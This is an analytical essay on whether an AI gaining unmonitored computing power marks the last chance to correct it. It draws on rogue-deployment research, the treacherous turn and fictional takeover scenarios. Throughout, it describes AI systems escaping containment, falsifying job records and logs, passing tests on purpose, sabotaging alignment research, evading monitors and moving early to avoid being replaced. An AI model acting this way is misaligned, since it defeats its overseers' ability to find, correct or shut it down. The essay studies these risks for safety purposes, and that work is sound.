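# Unmonitored computing power as the critical threshold in AI takeoff

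## The claim and the ideas it rests on

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher and writer on superintelligent AI, suggested that a dangerous AI system may pass beyond human correction before it is able to kill or permanently overpower humanity. He made the suggestion on 30 March 2023 in *Dangers of AI and the End of Human Civilization*, episode 368 of the Lex Fridman Podcast. The threshold might come when a system is smart enough to "get onto a less controlled GPU cluster", falsify the records of what runs there, and improve itself with nobody watching, becoming able to kill everyone only later. (A GPU is the kind of chip that runs most AI models, and a cluster is a large group of such chips linked together.)

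Yudkowsky hedged the remark with "it could be that", and it takes up a few sentences of a conversation more than three hours long. The wording comes from an automatic transcript, which can contain errors, so the sequence of events he described is more reliable than any single phrase. The remark fits his older argument that people must get a dangerous system right on the "first critical try".

The critical moment, in this sense, is the last point at which people could still have corrected the system, whether or not they noticed it. Nobody can identify it with certainty while it is happening. Suppose a system gets onto a neglected cluster and a technician finds it a week later and switches it off. That would be a serious incident, but the critical moment had not come, because people could still correct the system. Yudkowsky's suggestion therefore requires that the ability to hide and improve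 arrives before the ability to kill, and that nobody finds and stops the hidden system in time. The second condition is easy to overlook, and much of the disagreement is about it.

### Four links

The suggestion breaks into four links:

1. Access to compute. The system obtains computing power (compute, counted in chips or in operations performed) that people supervise poorly.
2. False records. Logs, transcripts or job listings misstate what the system did or what the cluster is running.
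3. Unobserved self-improvement. The system makes itself or a successor more capable, by retraining, redesign or better software around the model, while nobody watches.
4. Growth to lethal capability. The improvement goes far enough, on the compute available, to take the system from "cannot kill everyone" to "can".

These need quite different evidence. Access and false records are mostly computer security problems, and tests and real incidents can settle many of the questions about them. Self-improvement depends on how much progress a given number of chips can produce. Growth to lethal capability is the hardest to study, because no system has come near it and nobody can run the experiment safely.

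False records also matter more on some clusters than on others. A system doesn't need to falsify logs that the machines' owner never reads. On a closely watched cluster, it has to keep up the deception until the improvement is finished, which is harder the longer the improvement takes. That could be hours or many months, depending on what the system is trying to do.

### Weights, training and running

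A trained AI model consists mainly of its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Anyone with the weights and enough chips can run the model or retrain it. The weights are an ordinary computer file. At two bytes each, 100 billion weights take up 200 gigabytes.

Training sets these numbers. A developer feeds the model a huge amount of text and other data, measures the error in its predictions, adjusts every weight slightly to reduce that error, and repeats. Running the model doesn't change the weights. The model takes in a request and produces its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.

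The two activities differ enormously in cost. A common rule of thumb, for a model that uses all its weights on every token, puts the compute at

- training: about 6 × N × D operations
- running: about 2 × N operations per token

where N is the number of weights and D the number of tokens in the training data. Take 100 billion weights and 10 trillion tokens. Training then needs about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. A chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would need roughly 174,000 days for that, so a developer would spread the work over 10,000 chips and wait about 17 days. Running the finished model takes 2 × 10¹¹ operations per token, and one server with eight chips can do it.

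Retraining an existing model takes an intermediate amount of computing power. Training the same model on another billion tokens would take about 17 chip-days, or about four hours on 100 chips. The original developer has already done the most compute-intensive training, and anyone who obtains the weights benefits from it.

So "improving itself" covers tasks that need very different amounts of compute, varying by orders of magnitude. Rewriting the software that gives a model tools, memory and instructions may need almost no training compute. Adjusting the weights with a modest amount of new data needs some. Training a stronger successor from scratch needs a large cluster for weeks or months, which is much harder to overlook. Yudkowsky did not specify which of these he meant, and the plausibility of the third link depends heavily on it.

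### What a cluster's operator records

Clusters range from a few dozen chips at a university to hundreds of thousands in a purpose-built data centre. The operator may be a developer (a company that trains the most capable AI models), a cloud company that rents out machines, or a public institution.

Most operators routinely keep several kinds of records. The scheduler, the program that allocates chips, logs how many each account requested and when each job began and ended. Other software tracks each chip's activity, temperature and power use. Network and storage systems log the movement of data, and cloud companies also keep billing records. Operators keep these records to find broken hardware, share machines fairly and charge customers, and the systems that produce them weren't designed to catch a rogue AI system.

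Such records show fairly reliably that chips are busy and under whose account, but much less reliably what the work is for. The person or program that submits a job chooses its name, and heavy chip use looks broadly similar across many legitimate projects. Developers that run their own models often also keep transcripts of what a model read and wrote, which staff or a second model can review. Faking the books could mean falsifying any of these records, and a system that altered one kind could still be exposed by the others.

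### Takeoff and the idea of a threshold

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Estimates of its length run from days to decades. The length matters here because a hidden system would have to get through at least part of takeoff before anybody found it.

People have long disputed whether takeoff should contain sharp thresholds at all. In an earlier written debate with Yudkowsky, the AI researcher Richard Ngo gave a general reason to expect few of them: at every stage, people will do whatever the AI systems cannot yet do, so a new ability adds to a joint effort that was already working. Ngo argued that human culture was a sharp threshold because our ancestors had no other intelligent species to learn from. Yudkowsky accepted something like this for the economy, which is part of why he expected AI to have little effect on GDP until it could bypass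 human economies entirely.

Ngo's argument has two implications for the hidden cluster. First, a system that works in secret loses most of the human help that smooths progress elsewhere. Nobody knowingly repairs its hardware or debugs its training run, so it has to manage nearly every step alone. This makes the threshold later than AI-assisted research would suggest at first glance. Second, once a system can manage every step, that smoothing no longer applies, and a fairly sharp change becomes more plausible. Meanwhile, people outside would also be using AI, including to look for such systems.

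### Rogue deployments

In the 2024 paper *AI catastrophes and rogue deployments*, Buck Shlegeris, who leads the AI safety group Redwood Research, defines a rogue deployment as a running copy of a model that its developer's safety measures do not cover. He assumes that the model is powerful enough to pose a substantial risk of catastrophe without those measures, and that the developer applies them in every setting where the model runs, including use by the company's own staff. Typical measures are a second model that checks the first one's work for signs of trouble, and security that makes the weights harder to steal.

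The definition does not depend on motive. It covers both a copy that thieves run in their own data centre and one that an employee starts after skipping a safety step out of laziness.

Shlegeris divides rogue deployments by location. An external one runs on hardware the developer does not control, after someone or something has taken the weights out. An internal one runs inside the developer's own data centre, and the model, an employee or an outside hacker might have started it. He suspected that internal ones were the bigger problem, because a company can limit how much data leaves the building, which makes it easy to spot the theft of a file as large as the weights. But an internal deployment is easier to end than a copy on unknown machines abroad, because the company knows where the machines are and can, at great expense, shut down the whole site.

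A catastrophe that involves a rogue deployment happens in two steps. First, something goes wrong while the safety measures are in force, and a copy of the AI starts running outside them. Later, that copy does the damage. Shlegeris calls the first step an instrumental catastrophe, after which the final catastrophe is likely and much harder to prevent. This is close to Yudkowsky's critical moment but slightly weaker, because the final catastrophe might still be prevented.

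His reason for worrying about the first step supports Yudkowsky's ordering. Amassing power on a world scale takes either a few wildly superhuman actions or a very large number of ordinary ones. A system of roughly human ability can manage only the ordinary ones, and each gives the safety measures another chance to catch it. Starting a copy that the safety measures don't cover takes far less work, if the system already has direct access to the weights and to chips. Once that copy is running, the long series of suspicious actions faces far fewer obstacles.

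Shlegeris was unsure how serious internal rogue deployments are, and thought it depends on how AI systems do their work inside the company. He thought the problem was probably large if they do a lot of research with direct access to the weights, but the first step becomes much harder if they can do the same work through a narrow interface that never exposes the weights. He did not know what it would cost to monitor all internal use closely.

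The amount of compute also varies. A model might spend 100 authorised GPU-hours on something other than its assigned task, or it might control most of a data centre without anyone noticing. Shlegeris took even small deployments seriously, because a brief one could give a system the freedom to look for a longer-lasting one. The amount makes a very large difference to Yudkowsky's third link, since by the arithmetic above, 100 GPU-hours provides about a quarter of the compute for the modest retraining run and a negligible fraction of the compute for a new model.

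Some routes to disaster involve no rogue deployment. Shlegeris gives the examples of a model in ordinary use that slowly shifts public opinion and one that sabotages safety research so that its developer trusts systems it should not. In those cases, the critical moment would pass with every safeguard switched on and the cluster's records accurate. Hidden compute is one way the last chance to prevent disaster could pass early, and the case for guarding against it does not depend on it being the only way.

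### Breaking in, breaking out, escape and infiltration

By the autumn of 2026, the phrase "rogue AI" had entered the news, largely because OpenAI models had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, disputed the phrase, telling Scientific American that the system had cheated to do what it was asked to do. His objection is about the system's motive and doesn't settle whether any safety measures still covered what was running.

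Some of the confusion comes from using one phrase for several events. Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, distinguishes breaking in, breaking out, full escape and insider infiltration. Breaking in means that an AI system gains unauthorised access to someone else's computers, by technical means or by trickery. Human criminals already do this at a cost of trillions of dollars a year, and Sourbut regards the damage as largely manageable. Breaking out means that a system leaves the enclosure where its developer had put it. Both had happened by October 2026. Full escape and insider infiltration were still hypothetical, though Sourbut thought they might be near.

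The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, instead ranks events by severity. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) places three incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic models at Level 2 of the institute's loss-of-control scale. A single scale is convenient for regulators, but the four types are more useful here because they separate events that need different defences.

Full escape is closest to an external rogue deployment, in which the system or a copy of it runs somewhere its developer cannot reach. Insider infiltration is closer to an internal rogue deployment. The danger comes from a system that an organisation has let in and trusts as it would an employee. *I'm Sorry Dave* (2025) develops the comparison with employees at length and draws on personnel security, the practice of vetting and supervising human staff, for ways to handle a trusted AI insider that causes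 harm in pursuit of its goals.

Yudkowsky's scenario could take either form. "Less controlled" most naturally suggests somebody else's cluster, which would make it a full escape. But the phrase also fits a poorly supervised part of the developer's own machines, where a trusted system might already have permission to start jobs and write to the logs. Both versions require more than happened in 2026. A system can complete the first step, getting access to compute, by breaking out of its own environment and into another. It would then have to keep running there, keep its operators misinformed, and become more capable before anyone looked.

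## Why the last chance to correct a system could come early

Yudkowsky's remark gives an order of events and very little argument for it. The argument behind it has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Getting onto compute that nobody watches takes less than lethal capability.
2. While a system runs there, people do not correct it.
3. Its ability can keep growing there until it reaches lethal capability.
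4. So the last chance to correct the system comes at the lower level of ability.

The three premises cover the four links in Yudkowsky's suggestion: access to compute (premise 1), false records (premise 2), and self-improvement and growth (premise 3). The argument depends on all three premises. If each had a 70% chance of being true and they were independent, the chance that all three were true would be about 34%. But they are probably not independent, because a system good enough at computer work to hide on a cluster is likely to be good at AI research too. This would raise the combined chance.

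### Two thresholds on one scale

In an example with invented numbers, ability is scored from 0 to 100, and a system could get and keep unmonitored compute at 40 and could kill everyone at 90. While the system stays under supervision, its developer has chances to correct it all the way up to 90. If it escapes at 40, the developer loses those chances for the remaining 50 points. Gaining those points takes ten months at five points a month, or two months at 25. If the system's growth stalls at 60, it is a crime problem but never becomes able to kill everyone.

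Very little might look wrong from outside during those ten months. The developer keeps testing the copies it knows about, and nobody dies until month ten. By then, the last good chance to prevent the deaths has been gone since month zero.

Both thresholds depend partly on things outside the system. The lower one rises when operators guard their clusters well and falls when a company lets a system start jobs by itself. The upper one depends on the opposition the system faces. Kaj Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, points out that the skill at biological warfare that would make a system a major threat depends on how good the world's defences are. The gap between the thresholds can therefore widen or close while the system stays the same.

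The thresholds could also come in the opposite order, which a single number does not show. Sotala argues that a system could be dangerous without being superhuman at everything, if it had the few "crucial capabilities" that a takeover requires. *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*, the book chapter that the post summarises, holds that such capabilities could emerge anywhere between today's narrow systems and full superintelligence. A system that was brilliant at biology but poor at computer security might reach lethal capability before it could hide on anyone's cluster, and premise 1 would be false for that system.

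So premise 1 is a claim about the usual mix of skills. Shlegeris, of Redwood Research, gives one reason to believe it, which is that starting a rogue deployment takes far fewer steps than amassing power on a world scale. Acquiring compute is also entirely software work, while killing everyone requires results in the physical world, where experiments are slow and other people interfere.

### Bostrom's phases and the treacherous turn

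The philosopher Nick Bostrom described a similar four-phase sequence in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. First, people build a "seed AI" that can improve its own intelligence but still depends on programmers for most of the work. The second phase begins when the system becomes better at designing AI than the programmers are. Each improvement makes the next one easier, and by the end of this phase the system is far beyond human level. In the third phase, covert preparation, it settles on a long-term plan, hides how capable it has become, and may escape and gather more hardware. In the fourth phase, it is strong enough to act openly.

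In Bostrom's account, the system improves steeply inside the project that built it, and only then escapes. The last chance to prevent disaster comes while the developers are watching it improve, so prevention depends on how carefully they run their own research. In the version Yudkowsky gave on a podcast, the system escapes first and does much of its improving afterwards. It needs only enough ability to get away, so a careless university or cloud company could matter as much as the developer.

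Bostrom also gave premise 3 its most general form. He listed six strategic skills, including hacking, technological research and "intelligence amplification", and argued that a system that had intelligence amplification could use it to acquire the other five. He thought a patient and careful agent above a fairly low level of ability could eventually develop every technology it needed, and that humanity passed that level long ago. But he defined that level by assuming the agent faces no intelligent opposition or competition. A system on a neglected cluster avoids opposition only until somebody finds it, and it always faces competition from other AI research.

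Bostrom's best-known contribution is the treacherous turn. In this scenario, a weak AI system behaves cooperatively, and more so as it gets smarter. Once it is too strong for anyone to stop, it turns on people without warning. Bostrom warned against reading this too narrowly. A system might accept being shut down if it expected its makers to build a successor with similar goals, or it might malfunction in a reassuring way that leads the engineers to draw a false lesson.

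The treacherous turn explains why people might see no warning between the two thresholds. It can happen without a hidden cluster, because the developer may be the one making the system stronger. If a system expects its developer to keep improving it, waiting is safer than breaking onto a cluster at 40, which would risk exposure for little gain. Moving early makes more sense for a system that expects its developer to retrain or replace it, or that fears a rival.

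Sotala considers two AI systems that could each take over the world if they prepared for long enough. The longer one prepares, the more likely the other is to move first, so each has a reason to act before it is ready. A system that acts early might only be trying to gain enough independence to survive someone else's takeover attempt. Sotala therefore concludes that a system could first turn on people at any level of ability, from very low to very high.

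Early moves would presumably fail more often, and a failed move would warn everybody, but it could still do terrible harm. Sotala uses the term "major strategic advantage" for enough power to cause ten million or more deaths, which is well short of control of the world.

### The first critical try

Yudkowsky explained what he means by the "first critical try" in "AGI Ruin", his June 2022 list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. Engineers normally learn by building something, watching it fail and building it again. With a sufficiently dangerous AI system, the first serious failure kills the people who would have learned from it. He did not deny that people can learn a good deal from weaker systems beforehand.

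The essay gives several examples of a dangerous level of ability. Some amount to lethal capability, such as being able to design an overwhelming new technology and find a person to assemble it. Another is a system smart enough to get onto the internet without authorisation and build something smarter than itself on the machines it can break into. This example, which came nine months before the podcast and is nearly the same as the scenario described there, places the first critical try at the lower threshold, where the system cannot yet kill everyone but can start a process that ends in everyone's death.

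If the last chance to correct a system comes once it can obtain unmonitored computing power, before it reaches lethal capability, developers cannot count on correcting mistakes as systems approach that capability. They have to be right about a system that still looks fairly manageable.

### Many copies instead of one genius

Holden Karnofsky (2022), a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argues in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* that AI systems of roughly human ability could defeat humanity by outnumbering people and controlling more resources. Most of this tradition instead assumes that the system ends up far more intelligent than people. Karnofsky sets aside whether AI systems would have this goal, assumes that they coordinate against humanity, and asks whether they would succeed.

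His estimate rests on how much more compute it takes to train a model than to run it. He assumes that training the first human-level system, which he supposes might arrive around 2036, takes 10³⁰ operations, and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations a second. The compute that trained the system could then run one copy for 10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years. It could instead run 300 million copies for one year, a workforce equal to roughly 6% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money to rent more hardware and research ways to run more copies on the hardware they had.

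A more recent estimate involves fewer copies but a similar amount of total work. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, writes in *The Adolescence of Technology* that the resources used to train a very powerful model could run millions of instances of it, each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, on clusters of the size that companies project for about 2027. Five million copies at 50 times human speed, for example, would do as much work as 250 million people. Amodei adds that the physical world and slower software may limit such a system.

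Karnofsky's argument offers another way to close the gap in premise 3, because a hidden system might not need a research breakthrough if it could make enough copies of itself. But copies need chips, and large numbers of chips are hard to hide. By his figures, a chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second could run four copies, so a neglected cluster of 1,000 chips could run 4,000. That would make a big research department but is far fewer than 300 million, though such a group could try to acquire more chips, among other things.

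He considers two kinds of world. In one, companies run enormous numbers of AI systems, which might keep up what he calls "fakery", appearing to work for the company while using its servers for their own ends. In the other, people deliberately restrict human-level AI to a small part of the world's compute. He thinks the second world is in many ways more dangerous, because the first system to get free would find so much unused hardware. It could take enough servers for a few copies, earn money and expand, with little competition for server space. This world is closer to Yudkowsky's scenario, so restricting AI without also guarding the spare chips could make an early critical moment more likely.

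### What a test for lethal capability would miss

On the invented scale, a developer that tests only for lethal capability will clear a system at 60, because the lethal threshold is 90. The result would be correct but would give no protection, because the system had already crossed the lower threshold at 40. To catch it in time, the developer would have to test whether the system can obtain compute, keep people misinformed and improve itself, and treat success at these as serious even if the system could not hurt many people directly.

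The tests would also need a margin. If ability grows by five points a month and the developer tests every three months, a system could gain 15 points between tests, so the alarm threshold would have to be 25 to catch every system before it reaches 40.

A system's abilities are only part of what needs checking. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, argue that people understand too little about which abilities and tendencies lead to loss of control. They recommend starting with the setting in which a system works, the resources it can reach and the permissions it holds, because people can see and change these. A system that already has permission to start large jobs may need hardly any skill to obtain compute, so its lower threshold might be 15.

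The treacherous turn also makes testing less reliable, because a dangerous system may pass a test on purpose. Passing is evidence of safety only to the extent that a dangerous system would sometimes fail. Suppose a developer begins with a 10% suspicion that its system is dangerous, and that a safe system always passes. If a dangerous system always recognises the test and passes too, the suspicion should still be 10% after a thousand tests. If a dangerous system has a 1 in 20 chance of failing each test, 50 passes in a row should reduce the suspicion to just under 1%.

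The lower threshold, gaining access to unmonitored computing power, is safer to test. If a system tries to hide on a sealed test cluster and gets caught, its developer can learn from the attempt without anyone dying. Nobody can run the same kind of trial for lethal capability.

### Gradual change and rival systems

*Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) was the most detailed reply to "AGI Ruin" and appeared the same month. Paul Christiano works on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend. He denies that an AI system crosses "a crucial threshold" when it becomes smart enough to improve itself. He expects AI systems to improve AI through ordinary research, as people do, and to get better at it gradually. He also expects that by the time one system could decisively overpower humanity, others nearly as able would already have transformed science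 and technology, or killed people by less exotic means.

This is mainly an objection to premise 3. The hidden system has to outgrow a world that is also improving. If the hidden system gains five points a month and better defences raise the lethal threshold by three, a gap of 50 points takes 25 months to close instead of ten. If better defences raise the threshold by five, the gap never closes. Christiano adds that trustworthy AI systems would use up the "free energy" that a rogue one might have used to grow, which fits Karnofsky's fear of idle hardware. He also expects that systems able to double the pace of AI research would greatly speed up alignment research.

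Christiano agrees with Yudkowsky that people have to get alignment right on the first critical try. But he thinks Yudkowsky often moves from this to the much stronger claim that earlier experiments and failures teach nothing about alignment. He also doubts that systems would hide their abilities and wait to use them, because training constantly favours systems that do impressive things. That argument applies to systems still in training, but the developer's training no longer shapes a copy running on machines the developer doesn't know about.

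Christiano expects little time between weak systems and very strong ones. He also thinks that if incredibly powerful unaligned systems were running on a server farm somewhere, humanity would have very little chance of keeping meaningful control of its future. But he disagrees with Yudkowsky about how a system would get into that position.

A comment under *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky*, a later assessment of Christiano's post, accepts gradual and predictable improvement but suggests that it could still end in a jump to superintelligence. The commenter thinks the hard part is stopping at a system that can do research by itself but is not yet much more competent than people.

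Another answer is that the defending AI systems may not be trustworthy. If the hidden system is a copy of the best supervised model, the other copies may share whatever made it dangerous. Karnofsky argues more broadly that a balance of power among many AI systems protects people only if the systems don't side with one another. Replying to Yudkowsky on a similar question, Christiano argues that developers don't need to rely on the systems' own incentives, because they can train AI systems to compete at finding faults in each other's proposals.

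Christiano's objection is strong against a system that leaves supervision at 40 with few chips and has to overtake the whole field. It is much weaker against a copy that leaves at 85, when the best supervised models are themselves close to lethal capability, because that copy has only five points to gain. But in that case the critical moment comes late. The earlier Yudkowsky's threshold comes, the more growth premise 3 has to explain.

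### Disaster under full supervision

Along with premise 2, the argument depends on an unstated premise that people do correct a system as long as they are watching it. Shlegeris describes catastrophes without a rogue deployment that give a reason to doubt this. In one, the model that checks another model's work comes to approve everything, and in another, a system plans in text whose real meaning neither people nor the checking model notice.

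Shlegeris thinks the developer would usually have many chances to notice such a disaster, with two exceptions. A system might find an unusually powerful action, and the most plausible one he had heard of was corrupting the training of its successors. Or the developer might be unable to use its chances, for instance if it had promised customers such strict privacy that it could not look for repeated attempts at misuse. In the second case, the system runs on a well-known cluster with accurate job records, but in practice nobody is watching it.

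Sotala describes a version that needs no deception. A company keeps an AI system officially confined to giving advice. The advice has never been wrong, and nobody wants to risk their job by going against it, so the system is in control anyway.

A catastrophe could happen with or without a rogue deployment, so Shlegeris wants developers to show separately that a system cannot cause one while the safety measures apply, and that it cannot start a copy of itself that runs without those measures.

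### Finding a hidden system and shutting it down

Premise 2 is weaker than it looks. Nobody corrects a system that nobody is watching, but the conclusion requires that people have lost the ability to correct it. If an operator could still find the copy and switch it off, gaining access to unmonitored computing power is not itself the critical moment.

The strength of the objection depends on how likely operators are to discover the system and how much time it needs. Suppose operators have a fixed chance each week of finding the system and shutting it down for good. At 5% a week, a system that needs ten weeks to reach lethal capability succeeds 60% of the time, and one that needs a year succeeds 7%. At 1% a week, the system that needs a year succeeds 59% of the time. Fairly modest monitoring therefore helps a lot against slow growth but much less against fast growth.

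Even successfully shutting down a hidden deployment may not be enough, because other copies may still be running and the shutdown doesn't undo what the system already did. If the system corrupted the training of the company's next model, the problem continues in that official model.

Karnofsky considers the simplest form of the objection, that people could unplug the servers. He accepts that this would make things harder for the AI systems, but he expects a large population of them to find somewhere safe from shutdown, for example by persuading or paying people to rent property for them. He thinks a fairly modest site could house a great many copies. He expects some warning signs but not necessarily enough time to act on them, since people in civil wars and revolutions also go from peace to fighting quickly once they see an opportunity. His reply is convincing for a large, coordinated population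 but applies less to a single copy in its first week on a borrowed cluster, when shutting it down would be easiest.

### A moment or a loss by degrees

Official definitions of loss of control differ on whether it can be undone. Stix and colleagues found that the *International AI Safety Report* and the *Singapore Consensus* describe a situation with no clear path to regaining control. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI does not necessarily treat the loss as irreversible. An undiscovered system on a neglected cluster might count as loss of control under the EU code but not yet under the other two.

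Stix and colleagues prefer degrees. They placed 12 scenarios from the literature on a graph by severity and by persistence, meaning how hard it would be to interrupt the harm, and drew three categories from it:

- Deviation causes some harm or inconvenience and is relatively easy to contain.
- Bounded loss of control causes great damage and is difficult, but possible, to contain.
- Strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction.

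The categories suit disasters that have begun to do damage, but they fit poorly with the period between Yudkowsky's two thresholds, when a system may already be very hard to stop and has harmed nobody. Stix and colleagues used economic impact as a stand-in for both measures, so a well-hidden system would score close to zero until the end.

Their idea of a "state of vulnerability" fits that period better. In this state, AI systems have, or could acquire, enough ability, access, resources and permissions to cause loss of control once bad goals or a malfunction trigger it. Stix and colleagues think society will probably reach this state unless it carefully manages the pressure to use AI in more important jobs. In their view, crossing the lower threshold is dangerous but not final, because people could live in this state for a long time without disaster, given close monitoring, limits on what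 systems can do and emergency plans that are easy to carry out.

"Moment" is the right word only if people's chance of correcting the system falls quickly, such as from 95% to 10% in an afternoon after a copy gets onto unknown machines. The chance would fall over years if companies handed over a few more decisions and permissions each month until they couldn't manage without the systems, as in a gradual takeover that Sotala sketches. Even a slow decline could end suddenly. Christiano expects the change in AI to be gradual but still sees a good chance that a catastrophe would look like an abrupt coup with little opportunity to resist.

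## What written scenarios assume about hidden compute

Three scenarios follow an AI system from its training to the end of human control in enough detail to compare what they assume about compute. *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World* (2022) is a short story by Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist, about a system called Clippy. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) forecasts events at a fictional company called OpenBrain almost month by month and has two endings. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published in September 2025, includes a long story about a system called Sable. Gwern's story is the closest to Yudkowsky's podcast remark. In the other two, the system does its most important early work on its developer's own machines.

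### Where the computing power comes from

Clippy starts as a routine overnight experiment on 4,096 specialised chips, a run small enough that the company doesn't have to report it. The system copies itself to a rented cloud machine, where it runs very slowly. It then steals several hundred million dollars, spends it on rented chips at $50 million an hour, and finally takes over about a billion ordinary devices.

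Gwern counts each of the original chips as eight ordinary devices, so the first run used about 33,000 device-days. Half of the billion devices work on research. Over seven days they supply 3.5 billion device-days, roughly 100,000 times as much, which in the story is about 1,000 times the largest run people had ever carried out. (Clippy actually holds the devices for about four days before its successor is ready, but this changes the total by less than a factor of two.)

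The harder problem is that these devices are scattered and have slow connections. Gwern acknowledges that training a very large model on them would normally take so long that people would shut the network down first. In the story, Clippy avoids this by discovering a better training method, which cuts decades of training to days. Without that discovery, Clippy would probably lose despite having an enormous amount of compute.

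*AI 2027* is more doubtful about escape. In the scenario, OpenBrain's safety team finds in January 2027 that a model called Agent-2 might be able to break into servers, install copies of itself and avoid detection, if it wanted to. Agent-2 never tries, and Kokotajlo and colleagues write that how well it would do "as weeks roll by is unknown and in doubt".

The closest the scenario comes to an escape is in February, when Chinese spies steal Agent-2's weights, creating an external rogue deployment in Shlegeris's sense. By August, the leading Chinese developer has almost all of China's AI compute, about a tenth of the world's, but progresses only half as fast as OpenBrain, mainly because it has fewer chips. A copy hiding on a neglected cluster would have far less compute and no government support, so on these assumptions it would probably keep falling further behind.

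The system that eventually defeats humanity in *AI 2027* does not need to hide its hardware. By September 2027, OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies of a later model, Agent-4, at about 50 times human speed. The company controls about a fifth of the world's AI compute. Agent-4 has its own goals but no reason to leave, because OpenBrain will let it design its successor if it keeps looking obedient.

Sable also starts with authorised compute. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* quotes the relevant passages. Sable's developer, Galvanic, sets it to work on mathematics problems for 16 hours on 200,000 GPUs, or 3.2 million GPU-hours. Sable thinks mostly in lists of numbers rather than words. Yudkowsky and Soares calculate that it produces more than a trillion of these lists, and that a person would need 14,000 years to think as many words. None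 of that thinking would appear in Galvanic's job records.

### Who fails to notice

In Gwern's story, people mostly fail to notice Clippy for ordinary reasons. The researcher is asleep, and nobody is reading the logs at 3 a.m. Even on a graph, the jump in ability would have looked like a small bump. The alarm meant to catch weights leaving the company doesn't go off, because files of that size are common there. Clippy therefore hardly needs to falsify records at first, though it later impersonates customers to rent more chips.

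One warning does get through, from a government laboratory's own AI system, which recognises the danger and asks for an emergency shutdown. The managers who read the message have no authority to order one, so they rerun the analysis to rule out a false alarm. Meanwhile, Clippy destroys the laboratory's computer. By the time network operators start cutting connections, Clippy's successor is about to come online.

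Galvanic is more careful, and trains its models not to escape using about half a dozen methods that all worked on earlier models. But Sable develops new ways of thinking, and the method meant to raise an alarm doesn't detect them. This failure is more worrying than a researcher being asleep, because adding overnight staff would not fix it.

In *AI 2027*, people notice in time to act that Agent-4 may be sabotaging alignment research. An older model and other monitoring tools pick up signs of it, and the safety team writes a memo asking the company to stop using Agent-4. But the evidence is circumstantial, and a Chinese rival is only two months behind. In the darker ending, an oversight committee votes 6–4 to keep using it. In the other ending, which branches off at the same decision, people keep control.

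False records become important only after that vote. In the darker ending of *AI 2027*, Agent-4 and its successor, Agent-5, operate inside a company that knows exactly where its chips are. Agent-4 lies about its research and gives needlessly confusing explanations when asked about it. Agent-5 designs much of the system meant to monitor it.

### How long the system needs

Clippy goes from an overnight experiment to a much stronger successor in about a week, and humanity has lost within a month. It considers hiding for years or even decades, which would give it better odds if nobody had noticed its escape. Nobody is looking, but Clippy can't be sure of that, so it moves fast. Its haste works, but if real systems reasoned this way, even the suspicion of monitoring could push them into hasty actions that are easier to detect.

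The darker ending of *AI 2027* follows Yudkowsky's order of events, in which the critical moment comes before lethal capability, but it has no hidden cluster. It names December 2027 as probably the last month in which people had any plausible chance of controlling their future, and the AI kills nearly everyone in mid-2030. The gap between the critical moment and lethal capability is shorter than those two and a half years, because by late 2029 everyone knows that the AI systems could overpower humanity if they chose to. The systems wait because waiting makes success more certain.

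In an online note, *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, Yudkowsky and Soares explain that they wanted "an especially slow and comprehensible scenario, among plausible scenarios". They consider a faster version entirely plausible too, in which Galvanic tells Sable to improve itself as much as possible and the story jumps almost straight to superintelligence.

### Would a system want to change itself?

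All three scenarios assume that a capable system will try to become more capable. In *Won’t AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, another of the book's online notes, Yudkowsky and Soares give the usual reason, which is that being smarter will probably get you more of whatever you want.

Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024) that this overlooks a danger to the system itself. If people struggle to make a more capable AI share their goals, an AI system building its own successor faces the same problem. The successor might compete with it for resources or destroy it.

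Giving the successor the same training target doesn't solve this. Suppose a developer rewards a system for making paperclips, and the system comes to value bending metal. It trains a successor on the same reward, but the successor discovers that casting is faster and comes to value casting. The successor makes more paperclips, but the first system never valued paperclips themselves and now has a more capable rival for the metal.

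Salib describes a simple experiment in which researchers rewarded an AI for opening chests in a virtual world where keys were scarce. When they moved it to a world with twice as many keys as chests, it still collected all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. To pass on its real goals reliably, a system would have to find them among billions of weights, which people don't know how to do either.

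Salib then asks in what order an AI will become able to improve itself, recognise the risk of doing so, and align the result. In three of the six possible orders, the system improves as far as it can without ever pausing, because it learns to align its successors before the risk could stop it. Salib thinks these orders are unlikely, since recognising the risk seems easiest and alignment hardest. He therefore predicts that AI progress will level off for a time at roughly human ability, "at least if AIs have their way". *If Alignment is Hard, then so is Self-Improvement* makes the same basic argument much more briefly.

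If Salib is right, a system could reach a neglected cluster and then stop improving well short of lethal capability. The third step in Yudkowsky's suggestion would then fail.

The usual reply is that an AI system could improve itself in many ways that barely affect its goals. It could write better tools for itself, run on more chips, make exact copies, or train narrow models for single jobs. It could also make changes in small steps and test each one.

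Salib has an answer to most of these. He argues that exact copies may become rivals if each values only what it does itself, and he expects such goals to be common because training rewards a system for its own actions. He accepts that faster hardware is relatively safe for the system, but says getting it might require something as conspicuous as building a chip factory. This is much less convincing for a system that takes over existing chips. In replies to comments on the Alignment Forum, Salib, posting as petersalib, agrees that some changes carry less risk but thinks they are also less likely to transform what a system can do. He adds that a successor whose goals had changed would not want to change back. That is a serious problem for a system that overwrites itself, but less so for one that experiments on a separate copy it can switch off.

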